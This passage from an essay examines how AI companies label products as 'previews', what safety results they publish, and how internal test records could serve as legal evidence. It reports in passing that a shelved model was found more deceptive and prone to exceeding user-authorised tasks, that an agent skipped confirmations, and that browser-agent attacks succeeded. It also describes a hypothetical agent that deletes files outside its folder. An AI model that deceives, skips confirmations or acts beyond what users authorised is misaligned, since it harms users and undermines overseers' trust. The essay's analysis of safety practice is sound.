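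These frameworks also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An erased drive falls far below that threshold, and below those in California and New York. For such everyday failures, companies rely on other reviews, such as the ones Google holds before launching a product. A product team could easily accept a higher failure rate because the product is "only a preview" without breaking any published rule, and outsiders could rarely tell.

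### Previews with published results

Some companies have published detailed safety results with a preview, even when the results did not make it look especially safe. OpenAI released a system card for Operator at launch, which included the agent's 92% confirmation rate. OpenAI's framework cites the same card as an example of how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reported that 11.2% of attacks on Claude for Chrome succeeded in its tests.

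Publishing a failure rate helps customers, but they need to work out what it means for them. Suppose a user gives Operator ten tasks that each require one confirmation, and its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it asks every time is:

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

It would therefore skip at least one confirmation for about 57% of such users. Few people would guess this from the 92% figure, and they couldn't work it out from the "research preview" label, which gives no rate.

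Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced in advance which failure rate would have stopped the launch, so their published numbers don't show whether a product met a release requirement. If OpenAI had required 99% before release, Operator would have failed. Without a limit set beforehand, staff can judge almost any result good enough for a preview.

### Previews restricted because of risk

For a few models, "preview" has meant that the company considered the model too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published a long system card even though most readers couldn't use the model.

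The "preview" label mattered little here. If Anthropic had kept it but opened the model to everyone, an attacker would have had the same access as a bank's security team. The limit on access protected people who would never see the label, as restrictions on experimental aircraft do.

Google had treated the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reason to publish less, but two months after that launch it used the label for a product it released more cautiously. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, which *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent models are getting even better* described as an experimental reasoning mode for difficult problems. SecurityBrief US reported that Google limited Deep Think to trusted testers while it ran more safety evaluations and consulted experts.

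OpenAI's framework has also affected a model before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in preparation, had reached its highest danger level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations.

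The clearest evidence that a company will refuse to release a model came on 28 September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

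OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra as a research preview with a warning about deception, but it evidently decided that a label would not make up for the failed tests. The decision was easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with no other competitive model would have been under much more pressure to launch. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is stronger evidence that its safety checks work than a framework alone would be.

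### Internal records as evidence

Safety checks leave records, and an injured person's lawyers can demand the relevant ones in an American lawsuit. OpenAI commits in its framework to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. Jurors could therefore learn who knew about a danger, when they knew and what they recommended.

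Suppose a company's testers find that an agent deletes files outside the chosen folder in 2% of runs. They report that the agent is "not ready for general release". A manager replies, "Then ship it as a research preview." The company offers it unchanged to a million people, and one of them loses a drive full of work.

The company might have argued that he should have expected faults because of the label. The emails make that argument much weaker, because they show that the company knew about this particular fault, thought it serious enough to hold back a finished product, and used the label instead of fixing it. The testers' report would help him prove that the company could foresee his loss. The manager's reply might also persuade a jury to award punitive damages, which VandeHei and Allen write depend on whether a company knew the danger "and shipped anyway". The legal standard varies between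 states and is often stricter, but jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* awarded punitive damages against Tesla after hearing that it had ignored a recommendation from federal investigators.

Suppose the manager had written, "Give it to 500 testers with backups, block deletion outside the folder, and run the tests again in four weeks." The same "not ready" assessment would then help the company, because the company had acted on it. If a tester still lost a file, the company could show the jury its precautions, and would be in a stronger position than a company that had never run the test.

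A company's record that a product was "not ready" doesn't always concern safety. Missing languages were part of what Apple meant by Siri's beta label. A memo about such a gap would not show that a company knew its assistant was dangerous. The victim has to connect the record to the danger that caused the injury.

Companies may write less down. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to discourage candour, because the most honest warnings are the best evidence against whoever wrote them. They also mention the counterargument that AI companies can point to their frequent warnings and efforts to limit harm. That argument is much stronger for a company that followed its testers' advice than for one that only recorded it.

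Avoiding written records is also risky. Testers who can't put in writing that a model isn't ready will find it harder to stop a bad release, and a company with no test results may look as though it skipped the tests. Just copying a lawyer into the emails generally doesn't keep ordinary test results out of court.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could become evidence. If the company later released a model with equally poor results and called it a preview, an injured person could ask why it had applied a stricter standard in September 2026. Google's records could show when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities. If it finished the tests before 25 March 2025, it kept its promise to assess the model before release and was only slow to publish. If it didn't, calling the model "experimental" would be a poor explanation for offering it to hundreds of millions of people.
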